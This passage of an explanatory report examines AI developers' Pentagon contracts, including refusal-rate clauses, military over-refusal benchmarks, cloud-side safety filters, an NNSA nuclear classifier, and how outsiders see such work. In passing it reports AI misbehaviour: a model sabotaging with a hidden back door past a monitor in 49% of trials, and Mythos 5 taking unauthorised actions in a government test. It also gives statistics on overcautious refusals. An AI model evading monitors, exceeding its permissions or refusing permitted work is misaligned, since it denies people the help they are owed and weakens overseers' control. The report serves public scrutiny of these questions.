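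Some of those rules belong to the Pentagon, which can rewrite them. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood in February, so later changes would not loosen it. The published passages make this clear for only one rule, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites by its date, January 2023. That directive evidently permits such weapons, since the contract cites it for how to test them. In June, President Trump told Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), so OpenAI's reading of its contract could soon matter.

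OpenAI changed the surveillance clause within days. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which led people to ask what constrained monitoring would involve. Altman conceded that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday", according to an AFP report carried by Space War. On 2 March OpenAI published new wording that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys from companies. OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

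SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited an Axios report that OpenAI and the Pentagon had not yet signed the revision. By September, OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans was saying that the signed agreement reflected all three exclusions.

The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) quotes critics who were not reassured. A former Pentagon official who had worked on AI called the word "intentionally" a "get out of jail free card". American agencies have long collected Americans' data while targeting foreigners, and they regard this "incidental" collection as lawful. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, doubted that the contract kept the intelligence agencies out, since that would bar OpenAI's models from urgent analysis of the war with Iran. Alan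 Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, thought that OpenAI and the Pentagon might understand the same words differently, and that only publishing the contract could clear up the doubts.

Google gave up more in its April agreement. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* reports that, under the agreement, the system "is not intended for", and should not be used for, mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without proper human control. This wording states what the parties intend, and another clause denies Google any veto over lawful operations. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google says it still opposes both uses.

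Little is public about xAI's classified agreement beyond its acceptance of any lawful use.

### The same term in civilian contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, tried to go further than the Pentagon's standard wording. Its March draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have licensed agencies to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". It also provided that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that the clause would have overridden any conflicting terms of service, including those of a developer whose model the government bought through a reseller.

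The draft would not have required suppliers to retrain their models. A developer would have had to switch off the filters and instructions that enforced its usage policy, but it could have kept any refusals the model had learned in training.

Industry objected strongly, and in June the agency published a much milder version, taking comments until August. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the government's licence would now cover only the work described in each contract and the features the supplier sells commercially. Many kinds of company sell software to civilian agencies, and together they got the broad licence removed. The Pentagon deals with a handful of frontier developers one at a time, which probably helps explain why it got the term it wanted from most of them.

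### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The Pentagon's most direct request about a model's behaviour became public in September, when Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported on files that The Intercept had obtained through a lawsuit. In a heavily redacted update to OpenAI's 2025 agreement, numbered P00003, the Pentagon seeks a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003.

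Evans said that OpenAI "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'" and that its signed contract does not contain the phrase. He said the released file appears to be a draft that the Pentagon proposed before OpenAI had commented on it, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove the language after OpenAI rejected it.

The Intercept had asked only for final, executed documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. When asked whether the document with the clause was the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026)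 reports that a Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, also said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

All accounts, including OpenAI's, agree that the Pentagon asked for the clause. It is still unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed to it. The 6 February signature doesn't settle this, because the two sides could have signed a later text under the same number. Evans's denial covers every version, but Bliss's statement would be true even if a superseded version had contained the phrase. The denials also don't show how the military's models behave, since a developer can train a model to refuse less without a clause requiring it. OpenAI said in February that it was not giving the Pentagon models with the "guardrails off" or models without safety training.

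Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards on the model being used". It could also mean something much more ordinary.

### Why soldiers need fewer refusals

Military work involves violence, and developers train public models to be wary of it. A soldier searching for roadside bombs needs to know how people hide them, information a bomber would also want.

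*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 realistic questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. US Army veterans, one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions. The researchers searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", then had another model sort the replies they caught into refusals, evasions and lack of knowledge.

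Most models refused a large share of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 95% and answered 4%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47%, refused 34% and returned nothing for 13%, probably because a filter outside the model blocked the reply. Among public models, DeepSeek's R1, from China, answered the most, at 67%, so an American soldier using public models would have got more answers from a Chinese one.

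These figures are for commercial versions of models that the developers have since replaced. The veterans also picked questions that models were likely to refuse, so the refusal rate for everyday military work must be far lower. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models, but they also reported a poor result for their own company. EdgeRunner's version of an open OpenAI model, tuned for military tasks, answered 3% of the questions, no more than the original did. Training a model on military subjects evidently does not stop it from refusing questions about them, so military buyers have good reason to ask about refusals separately.

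The same question can deserve a refusal in public and an answer on a military network because the share of malicious users differs. Suppose that answering an honest person does 1 unit of good and answering a malicious one does 100 units of harm. If 2% of the people who ask a public chatbot the question are malicious, each answer does about 1 unit of harm on average, and the model should decline. On a classified network, where every user has been vetted, perhaps one asker in a thousand is malicious. Each answer then does about 0.9 units of good on average, and the model should answer. With these values, the model should answer whenever fewer than about one asker in a hundred is malicious.

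This argument supports lower refusal rates more strongly on a small network of cleared staff than on the unclassified part of GenAI.mil, which has three million potential users. GenAI.mil had recently added versions of ChatGPT and Grok tuned for government use when Vincent reported on it in September.

### When a low refusal rate becomes dangerous

The calculation assumes that the danger comes from unauthorised users. Some refusals guard against authorised users who make improper requests, such as an official who wants files on political opponents. Checking a user's clearance doesn't establish whether the order is lawful. A spy agency also has far more data about Americans than an ordinary chatbot user, so its requests to analyse that data can do much more harm.

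An overall refusal rate cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose a military model receives 1,000 requests and refuses 300, of which 290 are lawful and 10 are not, and the buyer asks for a refusal rate of 1%. A careful developer could retrain the model to refuse only the 10 unlawful requests. A careless one could make it less inclined to refuse anything, and it would then probably answer all 10 unlawful requests and refuse 10 lawful ones. Both models would satisfy the contract.

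FitzGerald and colleagues recommend "zero refusals" for military models, but they tested only legitimate questions, so their results cannot show how a model that never refuses would handle an illegitimate one. A sensible contract would set a low target refusal rate for lawful requests and a high one for uses the parties have agreed to exclude, with a separate test set for each.

Refusals matter even more when the model acts as an agent, because an agent may carry out a bad instruction before anybody looks, whereas a person may still ignore a chatbot's bad answer. A refusal can stop an honest mistake as well as a crime. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability, and Altman, while defending OpenAI's agreement, said that there were "many things the technology just isn't ready for".

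### Filters and engineers

OpenAI relies most on the filters and other safeguards it places around the model. It runs the model for the Pentagon from the cloud and keeps what it calls "full discretion" over this safety stack, which includes classifiers, small programs that sort requests or replies into allowed and forbidden. OpenAI says that running the classifiers itself lets it check independently that nobody crosses its three lines. It argues that this protects better than other developers' approach, and accuses them of loosening safeguards and relying on usage policies. The criticism fits Anthropic fairly well, since Anthropic could not enforce its two limits by technical means.

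Running the model only from the cloud is also OpenAI's main safeguard against its models being used in autonomous weapons. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the weapon itself, which it does not supply. This rules out a drone that carries OpenAI's model and keeps fighting after losing its connection, but it does much less to limit the model's use in the stages before an attack. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models for tasks including "target identification" in the bombing of Iran. A cloud-based model can propose targets, and if the person approving them has only seconds to look, the model's output in effect determines what is attacked.

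The other safeguard is OpenAI's own staff. A clause in an amended contract dated 27 February provides for company engineers to help government staff install and use the system. They would work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. OpenAI says that safety researchers with security clearances will also be involved, but the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. An engineer whose job is to make a customer's system work may be badly placed to report that customer, and a few engineers could not watch everyone who uses it.

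Google agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The files released so far for Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but the government has not yet released the equivalent documents for those companies' classified work, which may contain one.

| Developer | Limits in the contract | Refusals trained into the model | Filters and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until 2026 | Firm bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Separate Claude Gov models | No means of seeing or blocking misuse |
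| OpenAI | Any lawful purpose, with exclusions that partly depend on existing law and policy | Says the models keep their safety training, and denies agreeing to "minimal refusal rates" | Runs its own filters from the cloud, with cleared staff |
| Google | Any lawful purpose, with a statement of what the system is "not intended for" | Not public | Adjusts filters at the government's request |
| xAI | Any lawful purpose | Not public | Not public |

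Trump's June memorandum puts OpenAI's arrangement in doubt. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Companies also may not make material changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A filter that OpenAI runs and updates itself, and that blocks some military requests, seems to be what the memorandum forbids. Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. It is not publicly known whether officials have asked OpenAI to give up its control.

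### Who should set the limits

One argument for letting the government set the limits is accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress, Congress makes the law, and officers answer to civilian leaders for how they apply it. Trump's memorandum calls this an "unbroken chain of command and accountability". Voters do not elect the executives of an AI company, so if those executives can block a lawful operation, they hold a power over the country's defence that voters cannot take away. A company with very different politics could use the same power to obstruct a policy that most people support. A second, practical argument is that a commander cannot rely on a tool that might stop working when its supplier disapproves of an operation.

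In one reply, reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei says that AI is gaining abilities faster than lawmakers are adapting. American agencies can buy data about people's movements and browsing from commercial brokers, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's lawyers approved the use of Americans' location data without a warrant. Until recently, the labour required limited such surveillance. If an analyst needs a day to build a file on one person, files on 100,000 people take about 400 years of work. A model could build them quickly, and the law would be no stricter than before.

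Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, misjudged how much the law permits when she told a questioner in March that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercially available data at scale. A declassified government report from 2022 describes the Pentagon and other agencies collecting such data.

The Pentagon can argue that Congress should fix outdated laws, which is right in principle, but Axios found in April that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI. The main rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, so the buyer partly decides what counts as "lawful". The June memorandum bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", a restriction missing from Trump's earlier directives, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. But a ban on unlawful surveillance does little to address concerns about surveillance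 that the law allows.

Developers can also say that a supplier is free to decline work. If one supplier refuses to sell a service for a particular purpose, the government can still turn to another, and a limit in a contract binds the Pentagon only because its own accountable officials signed it. This reply is strong when the limits are fixed in advance and other suppliers exist. It is much weaker for a company that wants to approve operations one by one, or that could withdraw a system in the middle of a war. The Pentagon has good reason to refuse both arrangements, but a written exclusion like the ones Anthropic asked for requires neither.

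OpenAI says that, like any supplier, it could end its contract with the Pentagon if the Pentagon broke their agreement. Anthropic's experience suggests that doing so could harm the company. A developer that relies on investors' confidence to pay for its compute would have to be very sure of a breach before ending a contract.

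## Does national security work make developers put less into safety, or more?

Limits on what a model will do are only part of what developers call safety. Misuse prevention, which includes those limits, aims to stop people from using a model to do harm, such as building a weapon. Control means keeping a model from doing harmful things nobody asked for, especially when it works as an agent with little supervision. Model security means protecting the model's weights, the files that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's filters.

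A military customer may not affect all three the same way. The Pentagon wants models that rarely refuse its own staff, but it also wants to keep China from getting American models.

### What defence work could take away

Defence work uses people and chips that a developer could otherwise use for safety. OpenAI has said that safety researchers with clearances will take part in its Pentagon work, and those researchers will have less time for its public models. Defence work probably takes only a small share of a developer's resources, though. If the Pentagon had paid Anthropic the full $100 million a year under the 2025 agreement, and Anthropic had spent it all on staff, that would have been under 2% of its staff costs at the early 2026 rate.

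A customer can also influence what a developer tests. The Pentagon needs to know whether a model answers soldiers' questions and runs reliably on its networks. Tests of those things don't show whether an agent would deceive the person supervising it, and a developer short of time may postpone testing for that. CNAS describes a similar pressure that can exist without a contract, in which governments that want better AI than their rivals may give misuse and control a lower priority to move faster.

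Developers may also become reluctant to call their products dangerous, though this probably depends on the kind of danger. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because it could exploit software flaws on a large scale, yet the NSA adopted it. A warning that a model is powerful can attract a military buyer, but one that it sometimes ignores instructions gives the buyer a reason to choose another supplier. Defence sales are therefore more likely to discourage developers from being frank about control problems than about misuse risks.

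### A nuclear filter built with the weapons agency

Government can also contribute knowledge that developers lack. A private company cannot easily tell whether its model reveals dangerous nuclear information, because much of the information it would need for comparison is secret. In April 2024 Anthropic began working on this with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after American nuclear weapons.

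In Anthropic's account of the project, NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude, or deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, written so that people outside the classified system could read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier. The company could not show the agency its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

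The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly, which implies that nearly three-quarters of them were about weapons. In a test of 300 prompts, only about 80 would then have been harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations could still flag none of those 80 by chance.

Real traffic differs from the test because hardly anybody who asks about nuclear physics wants a bomb. If 100,000 people raised the subject, 100 of them had bad intentions, and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would catch about 95 of the 100 and also flag about 1,000 innocent people. Anthropic got false alarms when events in the Middle East led users to discuss nuclear weapons. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, identified these as discussion of the news. The classifier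 also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running.

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls the project "security theater", according to the AI Now Institute, where she is chief AI scientist. She argues that a model has only the information in its training data, so if Claude's data included no nuclear secrets, the filter has none to protect. This is a good argument against the view that the filter guards secrets, but a weaker one against the worry that a model could help somebody find, combine and understand scattered public information. The NNSA's red team was well placed to judge how much Claude could help, but Anthropic's announcement did not include the team's findings.

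The project also depended on the government's goodwill, so a dispute over military terms could have ended work that makes a public chatbot safer. After Trump's ban in February 2026, the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology, an NNSA spokesperson told Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*.

### Testing does not require a sale

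A developer can evidently have its models tested by the government without selling to the military. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, tests models before their release. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, before their 2025 Pentagon agreements, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. That month, about two months after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Commerce Department described the partnership with the company as "ongoing", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

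The Pentagon did not insist on such testing either. It agreed to put xAI's Grok on classified networks three months before xAI signed with CAISI.

The tests are subject to political influence. CAISI renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. A separate order put the NSA, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of setting up classified tests. The Brennan Center doubts that CISA can do its share, since the administration has cut its staff by a third. The NSA has the expertise, but it also uses Anthropic's models. Relying on them gives it a good reason to look for their faults, but also a reason to play down faults that would delay the next version.

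Government tests can reveal control problems as well as misuse risks. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after this and another incident.

### Protecting the weights

The interests of developers and the military agree most on model security. If a developer's weights were stolen, it would lose its most valuable asset, and a rival army might gain the same tools. Classified work also requires a developer to vet staff and guard buildings.

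However, much of that protection covers only the copy of the weights on the classified network. The developer also keeps them on the commercial systems where it trains the model and serves ordinary customers, and each extra copy gives it more to guard.

Anthropic had supplied classified networks since 2024. In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that training the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Almost two years of classified work had not raised the company's security to the level it wanted for its next model, although security might have been worse without that work.

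### Weaker pledges

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy that lists dangerous abilities to test for and describes what the company will do if it finds them. Some frameworks once included a promise to stop development if the danger became too great. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. Anthropic added this condition in the third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

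The Pentagon's terms cannot explain a retreat by all four developers, because Anthropic had refused them, OpenAI and Google had accepted them, and Meta gives its model away. Competition is a better explanation. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. National security adds to this pressure mainly through rivalry with China, which affects developers whether or not they have a defence contract.

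### The scorecard beside defence work

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades developers twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. The scores use the American college scale, where 4 is an A and 0 is an F. The table shows each developer's score and its defence work as of 3 June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

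| Developer | Score and grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Defence work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | Refused the Pentagon's terms; designated a supply-chain risk |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | Any lawful purpose on classified networks |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | Any lawful government purpose on classified networks |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D | Model free for US defence agencies |
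| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | D | US allegations of military ties, which it denies |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | US allegations of military ties, which it denies |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | Any lawful purpose on classified networks |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D | No known contract |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | Not graded | Agreement with the French armed forces ministry |

The scores show no clear relationship with defence work. The three American companies that accepted the Pentagon's broad terms average 1.65, and the three other Western companies average 1.44. That gap is much smaller than the differences within each group, where scores range from near the top of the list to near the bottom. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so even if the Pentagon's three suppliers had the three lowest scores, chance would produce that result one time in 20.

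Changes over time look slightly worse for the Pentagon's suppliers. OpenAI and xAI fell between the two editions, while Anthropic held steady and Meta rose. But Z.ai and DeepSeek also fell, and OpenAI and xAI had accepted the classified terms only in February, which left about three months for any effect to appear.

The institute also added "Military Use of AI" as an indicator in the summer edition, so part of any fall in a company's grade may come from the defence work itself. The reviewers criticised even Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The indicator belongs to the Current Harms area. If only the letter grades for the other five areas are averaged, the top four companies stay in the same order, but xAI rises from seventh to roughly level with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

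Openness affects the scores as well. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. xAI, which had answered before, did not answer this time and dropped from fourth to seventh. The institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. The scorecard therefore misses spending on weight security, the area where defence work is most likely to help.

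The comparison is more useful as evidence about the Pentagon's choices. CNAS wants governments to use their purchases to reward safe products, but the Pentagon has excluded the developer with the highest score and bought from xAI, where the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that the company wanted time to improve its model security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

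While delaying pretraining of its next frontier model, Anthropic was also moving over 100 technical staff from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, on top of dozens it had already moved, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help improve future ones.

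People disagree about how much the delay matters. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because smaller experiments continue, though he thought this slightly too low. He expects more from the 14-day wait, which he estimates would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps to it while AI increasingly does the research. These estimates of lost time do not count what the reassigned staff may achieve.

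A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the pause was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and been ready to use its chips for something else. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't settle this yet, but faking it by moving 100 scarce specialists would mean giving up a lot of their other work.

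Compute bills make any such delay costly. Anthropic's commitments to suppliers come to about $8 billion over six weeks. It would lose that much only if every machine stood idle, but it can use the machines to serve customers or do safety research. The main drawback is that its next model arrives later. A developer with little cash and few customers would find the same delay much harder to bear, even if it had never sold anything to a military.

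In November 2026 Anthropic had more money than ever, after its share sale, and a long-standing policy of putting safety first. Either could explain the delay, as could its separation from the Pentagon, so the delay does not prove that a developer free of the Pentagon is more careful. The separation was also incomplete, because the NSA had kept using one of Anthropic's models.

Two other cases offer a little evidence. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first model for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, partly because it did not want to start a race. The company was small and poor then, so wealth does not explain the delay. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after an incident involving its own models, according to Nolan. OpenAI was losing money and supplying the Pentagon, so neither of those rules out a pause. But OpenAI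 was reacting to an incident, whereas Anthropic said in November that it was not. A better test would be a delay by a Pentagon supplier such as Google that no incident had prompted, or a change in Anthropic's caution if it returned to Pentagon work.

### Investors as a rival source of pressure

Investors have far more money at stake than the Pentagon does. Anthropic's two private funding rounds in 2026 raised about 950 times the most its Pentagon agreement could have paid in a year. If money weakens safety, investors are the more likely cause. Amodei (2026) accepts part of this argument. In September, he warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom".

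Mowshowitz found signs of that pressure in Anthropic's October prospectus. He thought the company wanted to sound as normal as possible, so it mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI, a process Amodei wants to slow down.

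A prospectus may not predict what a company will do. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. A month later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next model, though only briefly and while smaller-scale research continued.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also doubts the value of the outside evaluators Anthropic has invited to work inside the company. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but supervisors have influence because the state can punish a bank that ignores them, and Anthropic's evaluators have no such power behind them.

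Founders' formal control limits what other shareholders can demand, though those shareholders can still sell their shares. Mowshowitz reports that a special class of shares lets Anthropic's founders largely run the company, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust meant to protect its public mission.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, when Amodei announced the delay, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh. A single morning is weak evidence, and the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, so they may have been recovering anyway. Investors may also have expected a six-week delay to cost little. A pause long enough for a competitor to win Anthropic's business customers would be a harder test.

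## What can outsiders still see?

Outsiders judge a commercial AI model mostly from what its developer publishes about it. The main document is the system card, a technical report on what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Anthropic (2026) summarises its cards on its Transparency Hub website, and some of the results are unflattering. In one test, a model had to do an ordinary job and a harmful one, such as creating a back door into a computer, without an automated monitor noticing. When the monitor could not read the model's reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time.

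Outside researchers check the system cards that AI developers publish. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to judge how much of each a reader could verify. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores developers on how much they disclose. Its *Anthropic Transparency Report* relies on the Claude 4 system card to score Anthropic's disclosure of how it gathers training data.

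People can also test public models themselves. Researchers measuring how often models refuse soldiers' questions could put the same 221 questions to 31 models because anyone can get access to them. Government testers often get more access than the public. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave American and British testers several versions of its models, from completely unprotected to fully protected, and let them attack new safeguards before launch.

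### Models that only the government can use

Much less is public about models built for national security customers. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), a short announcement from Anthropic, says that the models went through "the same rigorous safety testing" as other Claude models and that they refuse less when working with classified information. It gives no test results, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a system card for Claude Gov.

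The cards for commercial models don't show how Claude Gov handles refusals, because Anthropic deliberately changed that behavior. Anthropic reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a commercial model, refused 84.3% of a set of harmful coding requests and helped with 98.9% of the sensitive but permitted ones. The same two figures for Claude Gov would show whether training it to refuse fewer legitimate requests also made it refuse fewer harmful ones.

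Developers can publish information about models that few people are allowed to use. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 also covers Mythos 5.1, which only selected customers can use. In it, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did far better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the tests of hacking ability. EdgeRunner has also published refusal rates for its military models.

Many government users use ordinary commercial models on government-approved servers. Ask Sage, which supplies many developers' models to government users, tells customers in *Model System Cards* that such hosting does not change the weights, so the developer's public system card still applies. The card is a fair guide to what the model can do but a poorer guide to what it will do in practice, because behaviour also depends on filters, and Google has agreed to adjust its filters at the government's request. The Pentagon's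 GenAI.mil platform also offers versions of ChatGPT and Grok tuned for government use, and the commercial cards describe these versions only where the tuning did not change them.

Published rules of use are also less informative about government customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using its products to operate weapons, including for targeting, but adds that the company may agree to different limits with "certain governmental customers" if it judges the safeguards adequate. The clause doesn't say which limits Anthropic has relaxed or for whom. When Anthropic first made such exceptions in 2024, it gave examples of the uses it would allow, including analysis to combat human trafficking and identify covert influence campaigns. US Central Command has reportedly used Claude for "target identification" in the war with Iran, which a reader of the current policy would probably not guess.

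Outsiders usually learn about uses like that from leaks. Axios reported in April 2026, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Mythos. In August, Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA had "carveouts" with Anthropic, a term that leaves it largely unclear what the agency may do.

The developer may not know much more than outsiders do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in the American air strike that hit an Iranian school, according to The Intercept.

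| What outsiders want to know | Commercial model | Defence or intelligence customer |
|---|---|---|
| How the model performs and behaves | System card with test results | The commercial card, if the model is unchanged; for Claude Gov, a short announcement |
| What users may do with it | Published policy | Contract terms, which OpenAI has published in part |
| Whether the developer's account is right | Academic researchers, government testers and anyone with an account | People with security clearances |
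| How customers use it | Customers' own accounts and some company research | Mostly leaks |
| How much the customer pays | Totals in company accounts | Notices for unclassified awards, and usually nothing for classified ones |

The Pentagon did not say how much it was paying each company when it made classified-network agreements with several of them in spring 2026, according to the Miami Herald. An official said some of the companies did not yet have a formal contract.

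### What a lawsuit brought out

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request a federal agency's records, including its contracts, and can sue if the agency does not provide them. The Act gives no such right to see contracts between private companies, such as one between Anthropic and a bank.

The Intercept asked the Pentagon for its final, signed contracts with the frontier developers, then sued for them with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. In September 2026 The Intercept reported that it had obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The pages cover the 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and some later amendments.

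The files show that the Pentagon was buying more than software. All four agreements provide for the Pentagon and the companies to share information. The Pentagon may give the companies test data based on military tasks, briefings on its operations and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, comment on its AI strategy, and send engineers and policy experts to simulated crises. Google also agreed to tell the Pentagon about the AI tactics of America's adversaries, in both classified and unclassified sessions. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the files seemed to be the first explicit account of how closely the two sides work together.

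The companies also agreed to provide "risk forecasting" so that dangers in the next generation of models would not surprise the Pentagon. The public has no such right to a developer's forecasts. A military customer can therefore make a developer more open with the government without making it more open with anyone else.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute doubts that these forecasts are worth much. She told The Intercept that the developers' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and tend to stress risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She also said that letting developers report on their own products is a conflict of interest, and she wants independent assessment instead. The conflict is real, but only the developer has seen its unreleased models, so an independent assessor would still have to start from what the developer knows.

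The government blacked out the oversight section of OpenAI's classified agreement. It also blacked out the descriptions of products and services that it added to the agreements later, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Readers can therefore learn how the companies and the Pentagon exchange information, but very little about what the companies built or who checks how the military uses it.

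Even after a page is released, it can be unclear whether its terms were signed, as in the dispute over whether OpenAI had signed the "minimal refusal rates" clause. The files also came out late. The Pentagon signed the agreements in the summer of 2025, and The Intercept published its report more than six months after Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over their terms.

Anthropic's own lawsuit made information public sooner. In its complaint, filed ten days after the Pentagon announced it was cutting the company off, Anthropic alleged that the department had previously agreed to the same two limits it was now rejecting. The case went on to produce sworn statements from both sides, which an opponent can challenge in court, unlike a press release. But the public saw these documents only because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and then sued, and a developer that accepts those terms has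 no reason to put them before a judge.

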